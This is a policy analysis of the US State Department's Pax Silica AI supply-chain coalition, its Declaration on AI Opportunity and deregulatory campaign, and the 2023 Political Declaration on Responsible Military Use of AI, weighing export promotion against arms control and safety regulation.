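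The coalition grew faster than one early assessment suggested. In December 2025, a researcher at the National University of Singapore told Fortune that expansion would depend on "concrete mechanisms, such as financing, standards, or procurement coordination". By June, the coalition had more than tripled in size, though ABC Color still described it as resting on declarations of principle. Governments probably joined because signing required little of them and might later bring access to chips, investment or American officials.

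The State Department has expanded Pax Silica rapidly, although the coalition's loose supply-chain commitments don't meet the standard that the department's own DiNanno sets for arms control agreements, which he wants to be verifiable and enforceable. The administration's refusal to join voluntary texts on military AI therefore cannot come from a general objection to voluntary declarations. DiNanno could reply that a broken promise about weapons is more dangerous than one about minerals.

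### The concierge service

The State Department's concierge service, which began as a pilot on 19 February 2026, offers Pax Silica members logistical help and advice through American diplomatic posts, Edwards reported. The Straits Times' *American diplomats to ramp up efforts to help sell AI in Asia* says the service is meant to give trusted partners a "clear, expedited path" to the latest hardware. Diplomats everywhere promote their countries' companies, but the newspaper considers a dedicated service a bolder step.

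At the launch, the department said it would explain later how partners could use the service. It does not appear to have published how many staff work on the service, what it costs or how many sales it has helped close. Running the service through existing posts keeps it cheap, but adds to the work of embassies that may also have to present American positions on military AI to the same governments.

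The same month, under another scheme called "Edge AI", the department offered phone makers and mobile operators up to $200 million for secure, affordable smartphones in the Indo-Pacific. It wanted to displace cheap Chinese phones, which have about 60 per cent of the market in both Southeast Asia and India. Manufacturers from Pax Silica countries would get priority, according to The Straits Times. Proposals were due by 20 May, but the department could pay out only if Congress provided the money.

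### The zone at New Clark City

The coalition's most ambitious project is a 4,000-acre industrial zone at New Clark City, about 70 miles north of Manila. It would be in the Luzon Economic Corridor, a development scheme that dates from 2024. Asia Society describes the zone as the coalition's first "AI-native" industrial hub, and Helberg has said he hopes for several such zones in partner countries.

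The Philippine site was still a plan in September 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). The magazine also reports that the State Department announced a $250 million fund in March to support Pax Silica. The fund is for the whole coalition, not specifically for the Philippine site.

The two governments have disagreed in public about the zone's legal status. In May, Joshua Bingcang, the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the land, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippines had rejected the proposal. Helberg denied that the United States had sought immunity and said it wanted legal certainty for investors. Philippine farmers' groups oppose the project because they expect it to take farmland and displace farming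 and fishing communities.

### PaxPass and the June announcements

Helberg presented PaxPass at the June summit. The application is meant to speed the movement of "the critical goods that power the AI economy" between partner countries, and the United States committed $50 million to it, Jewish Insider reported. In August the State Department launched a program to speed trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). No public evidence yet shows that either has shortened delivery times.

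Helberg also announced several smaller ventures. One would help partners ship valuable AI products through Panama, and another would create an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies. The department would also set up a "Foundry School" with Stanford University to train entrepreneurs, engineers and managers in advanced manufacturing.

The announced sums for the smartphone scheme, the fund and PaxPass total at most $500 million, and part of that depended on Congress. The Commerce Department values the chip agreement with Qatar alone at tens of billions of dollars. Pax Silica is therefore fairly cheap diplomacy, and its budget gives little support to the idea that it took money from arms control. The argument would be stronger if it were about the time of senior officials and ambassadors, but the State Department has not published figures showing how much of their time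 the coalition takes.

### Whether shared supply chains bring peace

Helberg presents Pax Silica as more than a trade arrangement. When Qatar signed in January, he said bringing it into the same American-led framework as Israel "effectively fast-tracks diplomatic normalisation". A month later he told Jewish Insider that the two countries had for the first time signed the same document to agree that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". His argument resembles an old idea in international relations, that countries with profitable ties have more to lose by fighting.

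The Israeli and Qatari signatures are weak evidence for this. The declaration does not compare supply chains with ideologies or call for its signatories to recognise each other. Qatar signed it with American officials a month after Israel did, and neither government had to make a political concession to the other. But both signed another Pax Silica text in November 2026, so they have at least continued to tolerate each other as members.

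The United States, Israel and the United Arab Emirates held their first three-way economic dialogue at the June summit, which gave Helberg a different example. But the Emirates had already established relations with Israel through the Abraham Accords of 2020, so political peace came first and made the economic cooperation easier. Helberg was more cautious at the time than in his remarks on Qatar. He said the accords had shown that peace builds prosperity, while Pax Silica was showing that shared supply chains build "shared economic security".

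The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes the irony in the name of a coalition that aims to compete with China over supply chains. Elcano describes the coalition's aim as setting a political and material perimeter. Helberg told reporters in December 2025 that he wanted an advantage "so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it", and that the goal was to make America "the arsenal of AI".

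Pax Silica could make war between the United States and China more likely if trade discourages war by giving both sides something to lose. Its members are trying to trade less with China in the goods that matter most to AI. But the coalition might also reduce the risk of conflict. China does about 80 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining, according to Mother Jones, and could threaten to stop supplies during a crisis. Once other countries can refine their own rare earths, that threat will be weaker and Beijing will have less reason to make it.

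This is a reasonable argument for diversifying supplies, but it relies on resilience rather than on trade making countries friendlier. It also works only if Beijing sees the coalition as a precaution, not an attempt to hold back China's economy. Chinese critics already call Pax Silica a market distortion or a bloc meant to exclude others from advanced technology, according to NE Global.

Relations among the partners have also been strained. When Helberg defended Pax Silica before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 February, the hearing exposed a conflict between courting allies and alienating them with tariffs and rhetoric about Greenland and Canada, according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*. Elcano adds that Europe has little bargaining power because it lacks a cohesive semiconductor policy, and that the United States sees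 a divided Europe as easier to manage. The European Union still joined four months after the hearing, which shows that the disputes did not outweigh the expected benefits, though they may continue.

### Whether membership could secure restraint

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is the closest the coalition has come to a shared policy on dangerous technology. The United States signed it with Britain, Australia, four Asian partners (India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and three in the Middle East (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates), according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the text. The European Union and the new Latin American members did not sign.

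The text uses the administration's term "super intelligence", which simply means artificial intelligence for some participants, according to a footnote. The State Department had ordered its staff to adopt the term in October (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*).

The ten governments jointly described the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure they want to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, as well as technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could pose significant risks to the participants' economic and national security. Critical infrastructure covers ports, communications, energy and the digital systems that AI supply chains need.

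"Misuse" could cover some of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers, such as a criminal group using a stolen model to attack a power grid. But the governments did not promise to test models before release or to limit what their own armed forces and companies do with them. In its account of the signing, Israel likewise emphasised keeping sensitive knowledge from leaking, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

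The participants also resolved to create working groups, and one of the five proposed groups would deal with the security and resilience of AI. Members that favor restraint could use it to propose common tests for powerful models, or rules for reporting serious incidents. But another group would promote "pro-innovation policy frameworks", and its members might treat mandatory testing as a burden they are supposed to remove.

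Washington has things its partners want, including chips, financing and quicker investment reviews. It could make any of these depend on a partner's conduct, but the Pax Silica texts do not. Its power to withhold chips comes from American export law, which applies whether or not a country has joined. Qatar had been a member for ten months when the administration agreed to its large chip purchase. Membership may have made that agreement easier to reach, but the safeguards came from security conditions that the United States set separately.

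The partners also have bargaining power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose lithography machines are a bottleneck in making advanced chips, and American plans for AI supply chains depend on Taiwan. Countries with less industrial power can also refuse, as Bingcang says the Philippines did over the law in New Clark City. A threat to withdraw technology would also add to fears of an American "kill switch". Secretary of State Marco Rubio has already sent diplomats talking points to counter that idea, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*.

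Pressure on buyers would achieve only part of what arms control diplomacy seeks. Washington might get a partner to keep American chips out of a weapons programme without accepting any limit on its own weapons. A mutual limit would require the United States to offer restraint too, which the administration has not done through Pax Silica. The coalition also leaves out China, the country whose agreement would matter most for limits on the most advanced military AI. The members could agree on rules to propose to Beijing, but they would still need American diplomats with a mandate to negotiate them.

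## The Declaration on AI Opportunity and the campaign against restrictive AI rules

Pax Silica's founding declaration leaves its members free to regulate AI as they like. At the coalition's second summit, in June 2026, the State Department asked governments to sign a separate statement on regulation, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, and 35 did. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," said Jacob Helberg, who presented the declaration, according to Asianet Newsable's *Pax Silica Summit*. He wanted them to approach it through the lens of opportunity.

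Officials promoting AI exports could harm restraint diplomacy just by ignoring it. Helberg, the official responsible for selling American AI, went further by arguing against restricting it. The effect on arms control depends on what the governments signed and whether his argument extends to military AI.

### What the governments signed

The declaration's official title is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is about 400 words long and sets out three priorities, on regulation, cooperation and private industry. The governments use soft verbs ("support", "aim", "plan", "seek" and "endeavor"), set no deadlines and name no law that anyone must repeal.

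The signatories support policies that advance innovation and promote investment, and they aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which startups, workers and others can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". This passage is the most likely to affect safety rules. If a government required several months of outside testing before a powerful model's release, an American diplomat could object that the requirement slows deployment. The government could answer that testing makes the system secure and trusted, as the same sentence allows. The signatories did not define "pro-innovation" or say who would settle such a dispute.

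The cooperation priority is mostly about supply. It covers joint research on energy, critical minerals, skilled labour and semiconductors, which have little to do with safety rules. But the governments also plan to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries, and they endorsed lighter regulation in the same short text.

Under the heading of private industry, the signatories want venture capital to move more easily across borders and companies to have better access to data centres and computing power. They also intend to advance "trusted AI models", both open and closed. Open models pose a particular safety problem because a developer cannot take back a model's trained parameters after publishing them, and users can remove the safeguards. If a signatory later wanted to stop the release of a dangerous open model, opponents might cite this promise, although the signatory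 could reply that a dangerous model does not count as trusted.

None of the three priorities deals with severe risk. In the declaration, the governments did not mention accidents, loss of control, weapons or the armed forces, and they did not use the words "safety" or "risk". They used "trusted" six times, mostly to describe partners, infrastructure and supply.

MLex summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That summary is closer to Helberg's speech than to the statement itself, in which the governments never mention strict regulation or contrast opportunity with restriction. The statement is therefore milder than the position Helberg presented it as supporting.

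### Who signed, and how they explained it

Press reports often confuse the 35 signatories with the members of Pax Silica. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) describes all 35 as having joined the supply-chain initiative. Helberg, however, counted 24 members and 35 signatories, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Bahrain's ambassador, for example, signed the statement although the country had not joined the coalition, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports. The other signatories include India, Japan, Estonia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

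It is less clear whether the European Union signed. The European Commission announced that it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which it presented as a way to strengthen supply chains and contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty", but did not mention the statement on AI opportunity. Japan's government counted 35 "countries and regions", a phrase that could include the EU. The EU's signature would matter because a promise of pro-growth regulation would raise questions about its comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, whereas joining a supply-chain coalition is easy to reconcile with that law.

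Estonia signed even though the AI Act applies there. Its foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said a new era in the global economy had begun and that "as a digital nation, Estonia must keep pace with it", according to Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the statement as affirming a shared understanding on promoting innovation and cooperation. Neither government presented its signature as a promise to deregulate. Estonia could not have repealed the AI Act alone, so it gave up little by signing.

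That summer, the EU delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, though the transparency rules took effect on 2 August, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The statement probably did not cause the delay, which came too soon after the June summit. Earlier American pressure may have contributed. In April, Helberg told an audience in Brussels that European regulation was driving American companies away and that Europe was building up a technological lag it could not reverse for years, Nextgov reported.

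### From Bletchley to Delhi

The United States used to promote safety and opportunity together. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, it agreed with other governments to identify AI safety risks of shared concern. In March 2024, the United States, 53 other countries and the EU backed a proposed UN resolution on "Seizing the Opportunities of Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) lists India, Japan, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates among the backers. All four signed Helberg's statement two years later.

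The American position changed publicly at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice President J.D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, and the United States did not sign a joint statement backed by more than 60 countries, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The signatories, including China and Germany, wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy, taking into account international frameworks for all". Britain did not sign either, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025).

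Vance spoke five months before the AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320 directed the State Department to promote AI exports, so the new export program cannot have caused the turn away from safety language. This supports the common-cause explanation, at least for civilian AI, although the prospect of sales may have made the administration more determined to hold its position.

A year later, American officials linked the two themes at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who led the delegation, recalled that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Helberg and William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce, attended with him, so both departments that promote AI exports were represented. The White House summarised his message as rejecting global governance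 in favour of "real AI sovereignty", which partners would achieve with American technology.

Helberg argued similarly in June that sovereignty in the AI age did not mean being able to recreate yesterday's technologies. A country without its own chip industry can reasonably decide that a good imported system gives it more control over its future than a poor domestic one. But sovereignty also includes the right to regulate imports, and the administration tells the EU that it is using its sovereignty badly even as it defends national sovereignty against the United Nations.

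The summit's declaration was closer to the American position than the Paris text was. MeriTalk reports that it stressed "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest, and notes that this framing matches the Trump administration's positions. American diplomats did not necessarily write the wording, since India was the host and many developing countries are more worried about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of it.

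The change in vocabulary continued in June. Governments in Paris had called for "safe" and "trustworthy" AI, and the Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025 still called trustworthy systems essential (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The June signatories wrote "secure and trusted". An engineer can test whether a system is trustworthy, for example by measuring how often its safeguards fail, but whether it is trusted may depend only on who made it. The change is modest evidence because diplomats do not always choose such words with care, but a government that wanted to propose safety tests would have less wording to build on.

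India was also the first partner for the June approach. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration during the Delhi summit, and the Carnegie Endowment observed at the time that the coalition appeared to be the front end of the effort to promote American technology. The same month, the United States and India issued a statement on pro-innovation regulation, which the State Department presented as a counter-narrative to restrictive approaches. India was a valuable partner because it had just hosted the latest summit in the series that began at Bletchley with a focus on safety. Four months later, the department took the same message to a much larger group.

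### The case against restrictive rules

The administration's argument starts from the harm that delay causes. If an AI system can help doctors detect disease earlier, some patients will be diagnosed later than necessary while a regulator keeps it off the market. This harm is hard to see because nobody can identify the patients the system would have helped. Products that fail get into the news, so regulators have reason to be too cautious.

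Heavy rules can also protect the largest companies. Much of the cost of compliance, such as lawyers, documentation and audits, is about the same for a small firm as for a large one, and a startup may not be able to afford it. The June signatories wanted to lower barriers to entry and empower "builders" and "startups", so they could claim to be defending competition as well as growth.

The last part of the argument is that customers may turn to Chinese suppliers when American companies avoid a heavily regulated market or enter it late. International standards carry a related risk because Chinese companies and officials help write them. Nextgov reported that the administration would rather shape global norms by having the best technology than give authority to an international body that U.S. adversaries could influence.

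In Delhi, Kratsios favoured updating existing rules sector by sector over passing broad AI laws, because regulation tied to a particular use "best allows adoption", according to MeriTalk. A medical regulator would judge medical AI, and a banking regulator would judge systems that approve loans. These agencies already know what can go wrong in their fields, and a company would not have to satisfy a second regulator that knows less.

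These arguments are persuasive for ordinary products, but less so for the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers. A general-purpose model that could help someone design a biological weapon doesn't fall within any single sector. A medical regulator examining a hospital's version of the model would have no reason to ask about pathogens. Delay is also harder to justify when the possible harm is very large and irreversible, because regulators cannot learn from the first failure and then correct the rule.

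Whether AI rules favor incumbents depends on how a government writes them. A duty to test only the most expensive models would fall on a few rich companies and exempt almost every startup. A safety rule normally applies to every company that sells in a market, including Chinese ones. It helps Chinese companies only if they can comply more cheaply than their competitors or avoid complying, which is a real possibility with open models that anyone can download.

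The administration accepts that some models need checking before release. President Trump signed an executive order in June, the same week that Helberg criticised supranational governance, that calls on companies to give the federal government early access to their models so it can check for cybersecurity and national security risks. Participation is voluntary, according to Nextgov. At the summit later that month, Helberg said the administration had taken a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, to protect partners from attacks. He said he viewed danger "in a practical way", as a matter of critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

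The June statement gives the other signatories no part in that review. They could have asked for a summary of the results, or for help setting up similar reviews, without creating an international regulator. Such requests seem compatible with Helberg's openness to coordinating on "real-world harms." The administration would have had to share some sensitive findings, but it would also have given its partners a reason to trust American models, one that Chinese suppliers could not easily match.

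Other American texts leave room for such rules. *The AI Prosperity Compact*, a G20-linked pledge from the US Department of Commerce, supports "sector-specific, risk-based approaches to AI deployment". The compact is mainly about training workers and says little about dangerous models. But defenders of the EU's AI Act often use the phrase "risk-based", and its use here suggests that the administration objects more to the scope and burden of particular rules than to risk-based regulation itself.

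### The assurance that buyers want

Customers want assurance as well as speed, which is the most practical argument against the administration's position. A health ministry that buys an AI system has to defend the purchase if something goes wrong, and a safety rule helps it do so. If New York University's Development Research Institute is right that dismissing such rules drives hesitant buyers to Chinese suppliers, Helberg's message in Brussels could cost American companies some of the sales he wants them to make.

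The 35 signatures are weak evidence against this reply. They show that many governments were willing to endorse the American approach in public, but signing required no change in the law. Purchases would be a better test. Jeffrey Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, supports the coalition but thinks partners may choose less secure AI if they see no clear benefits from it. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, he lists few tangible results so far and notes the criticism that the coalition is non-binding and centred on the United States.

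Two US partners, Singapore and Kazakhstan, have joined both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. The United Nations is also continuing its AI forum, with a second session planned for New York in May 2027, according to Brookings. Governments that want common rules can pursue them in these forums, and the United States will have less influence over the result if it stays away.

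The United States, as the seller, also wants assurance that its chips will not reach China. In February 2026, the Emirati company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It would use cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits, and G42 offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries, according to Middle East AI News. The system addresses the American concern about China but would not show whether a model running on those chips is safe.

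G42's offer nevertheless resembles the hardware monitoring that some researchers propose for verifying an AI arms control agreement. A company from a country that wants chips was willing to accept close inspection to get them. If the technology works as G42 describes, export promotion could help develop and pay for a tool that arms control negotiators need. However, G42 would only be opening its own data centres to American checks, whereas an agreement with China would require American companies to open theirs.

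### Opposition to regulation and opposition to arms control

A government can oppose heavy regulation of its own companies and still want arms control. Ronald Reagan campaigned against regulation at home and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the Soviet Union. Conversely, the EU regulates civilian AI more strictly than the United States does, but its AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

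Most of the administration's case against regulation does not apply to limits on military AI. A commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not delay a diagnostic tool or keep a startup out of the business software market. The argument about China also changes, because an arms control agreement is meant to bind China too. To reject such an agreement, the administration needs different reasons, such as doubts about verification or a belief that the United States would gain more by remaining unrestricted. DiNanno's demand for verifiable and enforceable agreements is one such reason, and it is unrelated to exports.

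The June statement therefore gives little indication of whether its signatories would accept limits on military AI. They remain free to support such limits, and American diplomats could propose them to the same governments without contradicting the statement. The tone of Helberg's speech would make this harder, since a listener who has just heard that restriction is the wrong way to think about AI may wonder why weapons are different.

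The administration's distrust of international institutions is one thing the two kinds of opposition have in common. President Trump has directed officials to withdraw from several global bodies and has cut funding for others, according to Nextgov. This affects UN talks on weapons as much as those on civilian AI, though it leaves room for direct agreements with another government.

Arms control and domestic regulation also overlap for the most powerful civilian models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty that would be arms control between states, but each state would have to carry it out by regulating its own laboratories, probably more strictly than any existing AI law does. The administration's economic objections to regulation therefore apply in full, and an official could cite the promise of a pro-growth regulatory environment against the treaty.

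Safety advocates who hope to work with the State Department on rules for how armed forces use AI therefore have to overcome its doubts about unverifiable promises. If they want limits on civilian laboratories, they also have to overcome Helberg's campaign, which could continue in the coalition's planned working group on pro-innovation policy.

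## The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, 2023 to 2025

Well before Helberg collected 35 signatures for AI opportunity, the State Department's arms control officials had used the same method for military AI. Their short, voluntary text on how armed forces should use AI gained the support of a growing number of governments. Bonnie Jenkins, who then held DiNanno's current post, launched the Political Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, at the end of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). She hoped it would be "a focal point for international cooperation", according to an Associated Press story in The Independent.

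Thirteen months later, 54 states had endorsed a revised version. The work stopped in 2025, and the State Department does not appear to have explained why.

### The February draft

Jenkins told the summit that the United States approached military AI with "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should gain its benefits while using it safely and within the law of war. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey published for the American Society of International Law, explains that this approach is meant to enable military AI by putting guardrails around it. The United States preferred guardrails to a new treaty because it considered existing law adequate and wanted to leave its forces some flexibility.

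The first version, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), presented twelve statements as "best practices". Most of their content came from rules the Pentagon had written for itself. In 2020 the Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. NATO's principles for military AI were very similar. The Pentagon had also updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, three weeks before the summit. Jenkins was therefore asking other governments to adopt practices that the American armed forces already claimed to follow.

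No other government publicly endorsed the text at first, and State had still announced no endorsements when the survey appeared at the end of October 2023. The February text gave the department a starting position, and American diplomats negotiated its wording with other governments over the following months.

### What changed by November

The most important change was the removal of a provision on nuclear weapons. The February text said that states should keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using them. Because it included "informing", the provision would have covered the systems that warn a president of incoming missiles as well as the order to launch.

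Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, reports that many prospective signatories objected to the provision because they thought agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would help to legitimise the weapons. These governments wanted more nuclear restraint, so dropping the provision does not show that they were indifferent to the danger.

Dropping the provision had limited practical effect. The United States, Britain and France are the only governments with nuclear weapons that endorsed the November version, and all three had already made the same promise in a joint statement. The United States had also repeated it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The provision would have put dozens of other governments behind the principle, which might have helped in later talks with Russia and China, but it would not have changed how any endorser handled its own weapons. Depp suggested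 pursuing the promise among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons.

The revision dropped a second phrase on human control. The February text called for AI weapons to maintain "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*. The revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* instead calls for people who use or approve a system to have enough training to make "context-informed judgments" about it. Neither wording requires a person to approve each attack, and under the February text a government could have decided that a very low level of judgment was "appropriate".

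Other revisions made the text stronger. The February version required only that defence personnel be able to audit how developers had built a system, while the November version also required the methods, data and documentation to be transparent to them. The new text also named automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking about it. Its opening paragraph says that all military use of AI must comply with international law, where the earlier version referred only to humanitarian law in armed conflict.

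In the official text, endorsers commit to "pursue continued discussions" with each other, although Depp writes that the negotiators also dropped a promise to keep discussing these practices. The negotiators may have moved the promise from the numbered list to the commitments at the end. That move and the removal of the nuclear provision would explain why the list shrank from twelve items to ten.

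### What the ten measures ask of an army

Steene and Jenks (2023), two Pentagon officials, published a commentary on each measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. One of them had helped to develop the declaration, and both wanted to promote it, but their commentary is useful because it shows how the American side understood its own wording.

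Under the declaration, an army developing software to pick out enemy vehicles in drone footage, for example, should first define what the software is for and design it for that purpose. It should then test the software, and keep testing it for as long as it is in service. If the software keeps learning after deployment, the army should monitor it to confirm that the critical safety features still work. Steene and Jenks say the rigour of the testing should depend on how much harm a failure could do. This matters because the declaration covers every military use of AI, including payroll.

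The army should also check that it will use the software lawfully. The declaration gives legal reviews as an example, and Steene and Jenks add training in the law of war and a procedure for reporting violations. Beyond what the law requires, governments should consider whether AI could help them protect civilians better.

Under the Declaration, senior officials should oversee the software's development and deployment if it counts as "high-consequence". In the United States, Directive 3000.09 already required senior reviews of most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Declaration's measure on senior oversight stops at deployment. After that, commanders and operators should take appropriate care and know what the system can and cannot do. An operator who knows that the software confuses tractors with military trucks in poor light is less likely to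 accept its answer automatically.

The last measure calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks compare these safeguards with the automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react faster than a person could. Of the ten measures, this one is closest to AI safety researchers' concern about loss of control. However, it sets no standard for how reliable the shutdown must be, and it lets each government decide what counts as an appropriate safeguard.

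Another measure concerns "unintended bias". Steene and Jenks explain that the word "unintended" is deliberate, since an army might want its software for screening promotion candidates to favour those who speak foreign languages.

None of this lets one country check another's compliance. A state's own "relevant defense personnel" have the right to examine a system's data and design, but Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the measure does not extend to anyone outside the state's defence establishment. Endorsers promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each decides for itself what is appropriate.

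### From 32 endorsements to 54

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements in London on 1 November 2023, during the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Steene and Jenks count 32 endorsements, while Depp counts 31, perhaps because he left out the United States.

On 13 November, the U.S. State Department said that the United States had joined 45 other states to begin carrying out the declaration. Most were European, but the list also included Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and four African countries (Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco). By the end of that week, the total was 47 (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

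Growth then slowed. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024) reported that a Pentagon official put the number of participating governments at 51 in early January 2024. The number reached 54 in March, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). More governments may have joined later that year.

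The early rise in endorsements shows that the November revision succeeded diplomatically. A text with no public supporters in October had dozens two weeks later, including most of America's closest military allies. Surprisingly, Norway, a NATO member, had still not endorsed it by March 2024, and neither had the Philippines, where the United States might want to base autonomous systems. Depp thought a missing endorsement could cause trouble in joint operations if an ally's forces refused to work with systems they considered unsafe.

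### The plenary and the working groups

The declaration could change how armies behaved only if officials in each country turned its general words into procedures. American officials planned regular meetings for this purpose. At the first, on 19 and 20 March 2024, the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries. More countries attended than had endorsed the text, so some governments evidently came to listen before deciding whether to endorse it.

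The endorsers planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. Bahrain had not been on the November list. Between the yearly plenaries, the State Department encouraged governments to exchange ideas or practise with new AI technology in war games, Fox News reported. A senior department official described the aim as "building practical capacity". A small defence ministry with no AI testing staff could learn from the Pentagon's methods instead of inventing its own.

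The State Department's arms control bureau was still promoting this work in May 2024, when a senior bureau official briefed journalists in the Indo-Pacific on responsible military use of AI and compliance with the chemical weapons ban (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024).

### How much restraint it contained

The Political Declaration was a weak form of restraint diplomacy. Its endorsers accepted common standards for their own conduct, which the signatories of Pax Silica and the Declaration on AI Opportunity did not. But its ten measures do not forbid any weapon, limit how many a country may have, or create new legal duties. The American fact sheet listed preserving states' ability to develop and use military AI among the declaration's goals.

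The declaration added very little to existing US policy. Its measure on bias, for instance, is almost a copy of a Pentagon principle. A government that promises to continue its existing policy gives up something only if it later wants to change that policy. The promise is still worth having, because making it publicly to dozens of partners should make the policy harder to abandon, but how much harder depends on how much a later administration cares about the promise.

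A more serious weakness was that China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had not endorsed the declaration by the time of the plenary. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Fox News that the meeting was "about information sharing not policymaking" and that the countries whose military AI was most worrying would not be there. In November 2023, Wang reported for the South China Morning Post that some analysts thought China preferred taking part in multilateral discussions to accepting limits on its military options.

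Campaigners for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which many governments wanted and the United States opposed, had a different objection. They suspected that Washington was offering a voluntary text to draw support away from the treaty. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

The suspicion was reasonable, given American policy, but endorsing the declaration did not stop a government from supporting a treaty. Its text is explicitly "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere. Austria, the clearest example, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons as early as 2018 and introduced a UN resolution on them in 2023. It also endorsed the declaration and agreed to chair one of the working groups. Austrian officials evidently thought they could improve military practice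 while they waited for a treaty.

### The case for norms and practice

Steene and Jenks called the declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step". The State Department expected strong international norms to develop from it over a period of years. Governments would first agree on what careful use of military AI involves. Their armed forces would then write this into their procedures and compare results. Eventually, a country that fielded an untested system would have to explain itself to its partners.

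Another argument for this approach is that many of the measures are useful even if an adversary ignores them. Software that fails in combat endangers the army that uses it, so testing benefits that army whatever China does. By contrast, a country that limits its missiles when its rival does not may become the weaker of the two. The absence of China and Russia therefore matters less for the measures on testing and training than it would for an arms control treaty.

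This reasoning has limits when speed gives an advantage. If one side believes its opponent is rushing AI weapons into service, it may see thorough testing as a dangerous delay. Both sides also face the danger that two automated systems could escalate a crisis before anyone intervenes. Careful practice by one country would reduce that danger but not remove it, and an agreement to address it would have to include the rival.

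In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn make a more practical argument for working with armed forces as they adopt AI. They write that militaries mainly want to learn how to use it safely and effectively. UN negotiations move slowly and concentrate on restrictions, so diplomats risk writing rules for systems they no longer understand. Militaries are deploying AI under inconsistent policies, or none, and have little chance to learn from each other. The declaration's working groups could have given them that chance.

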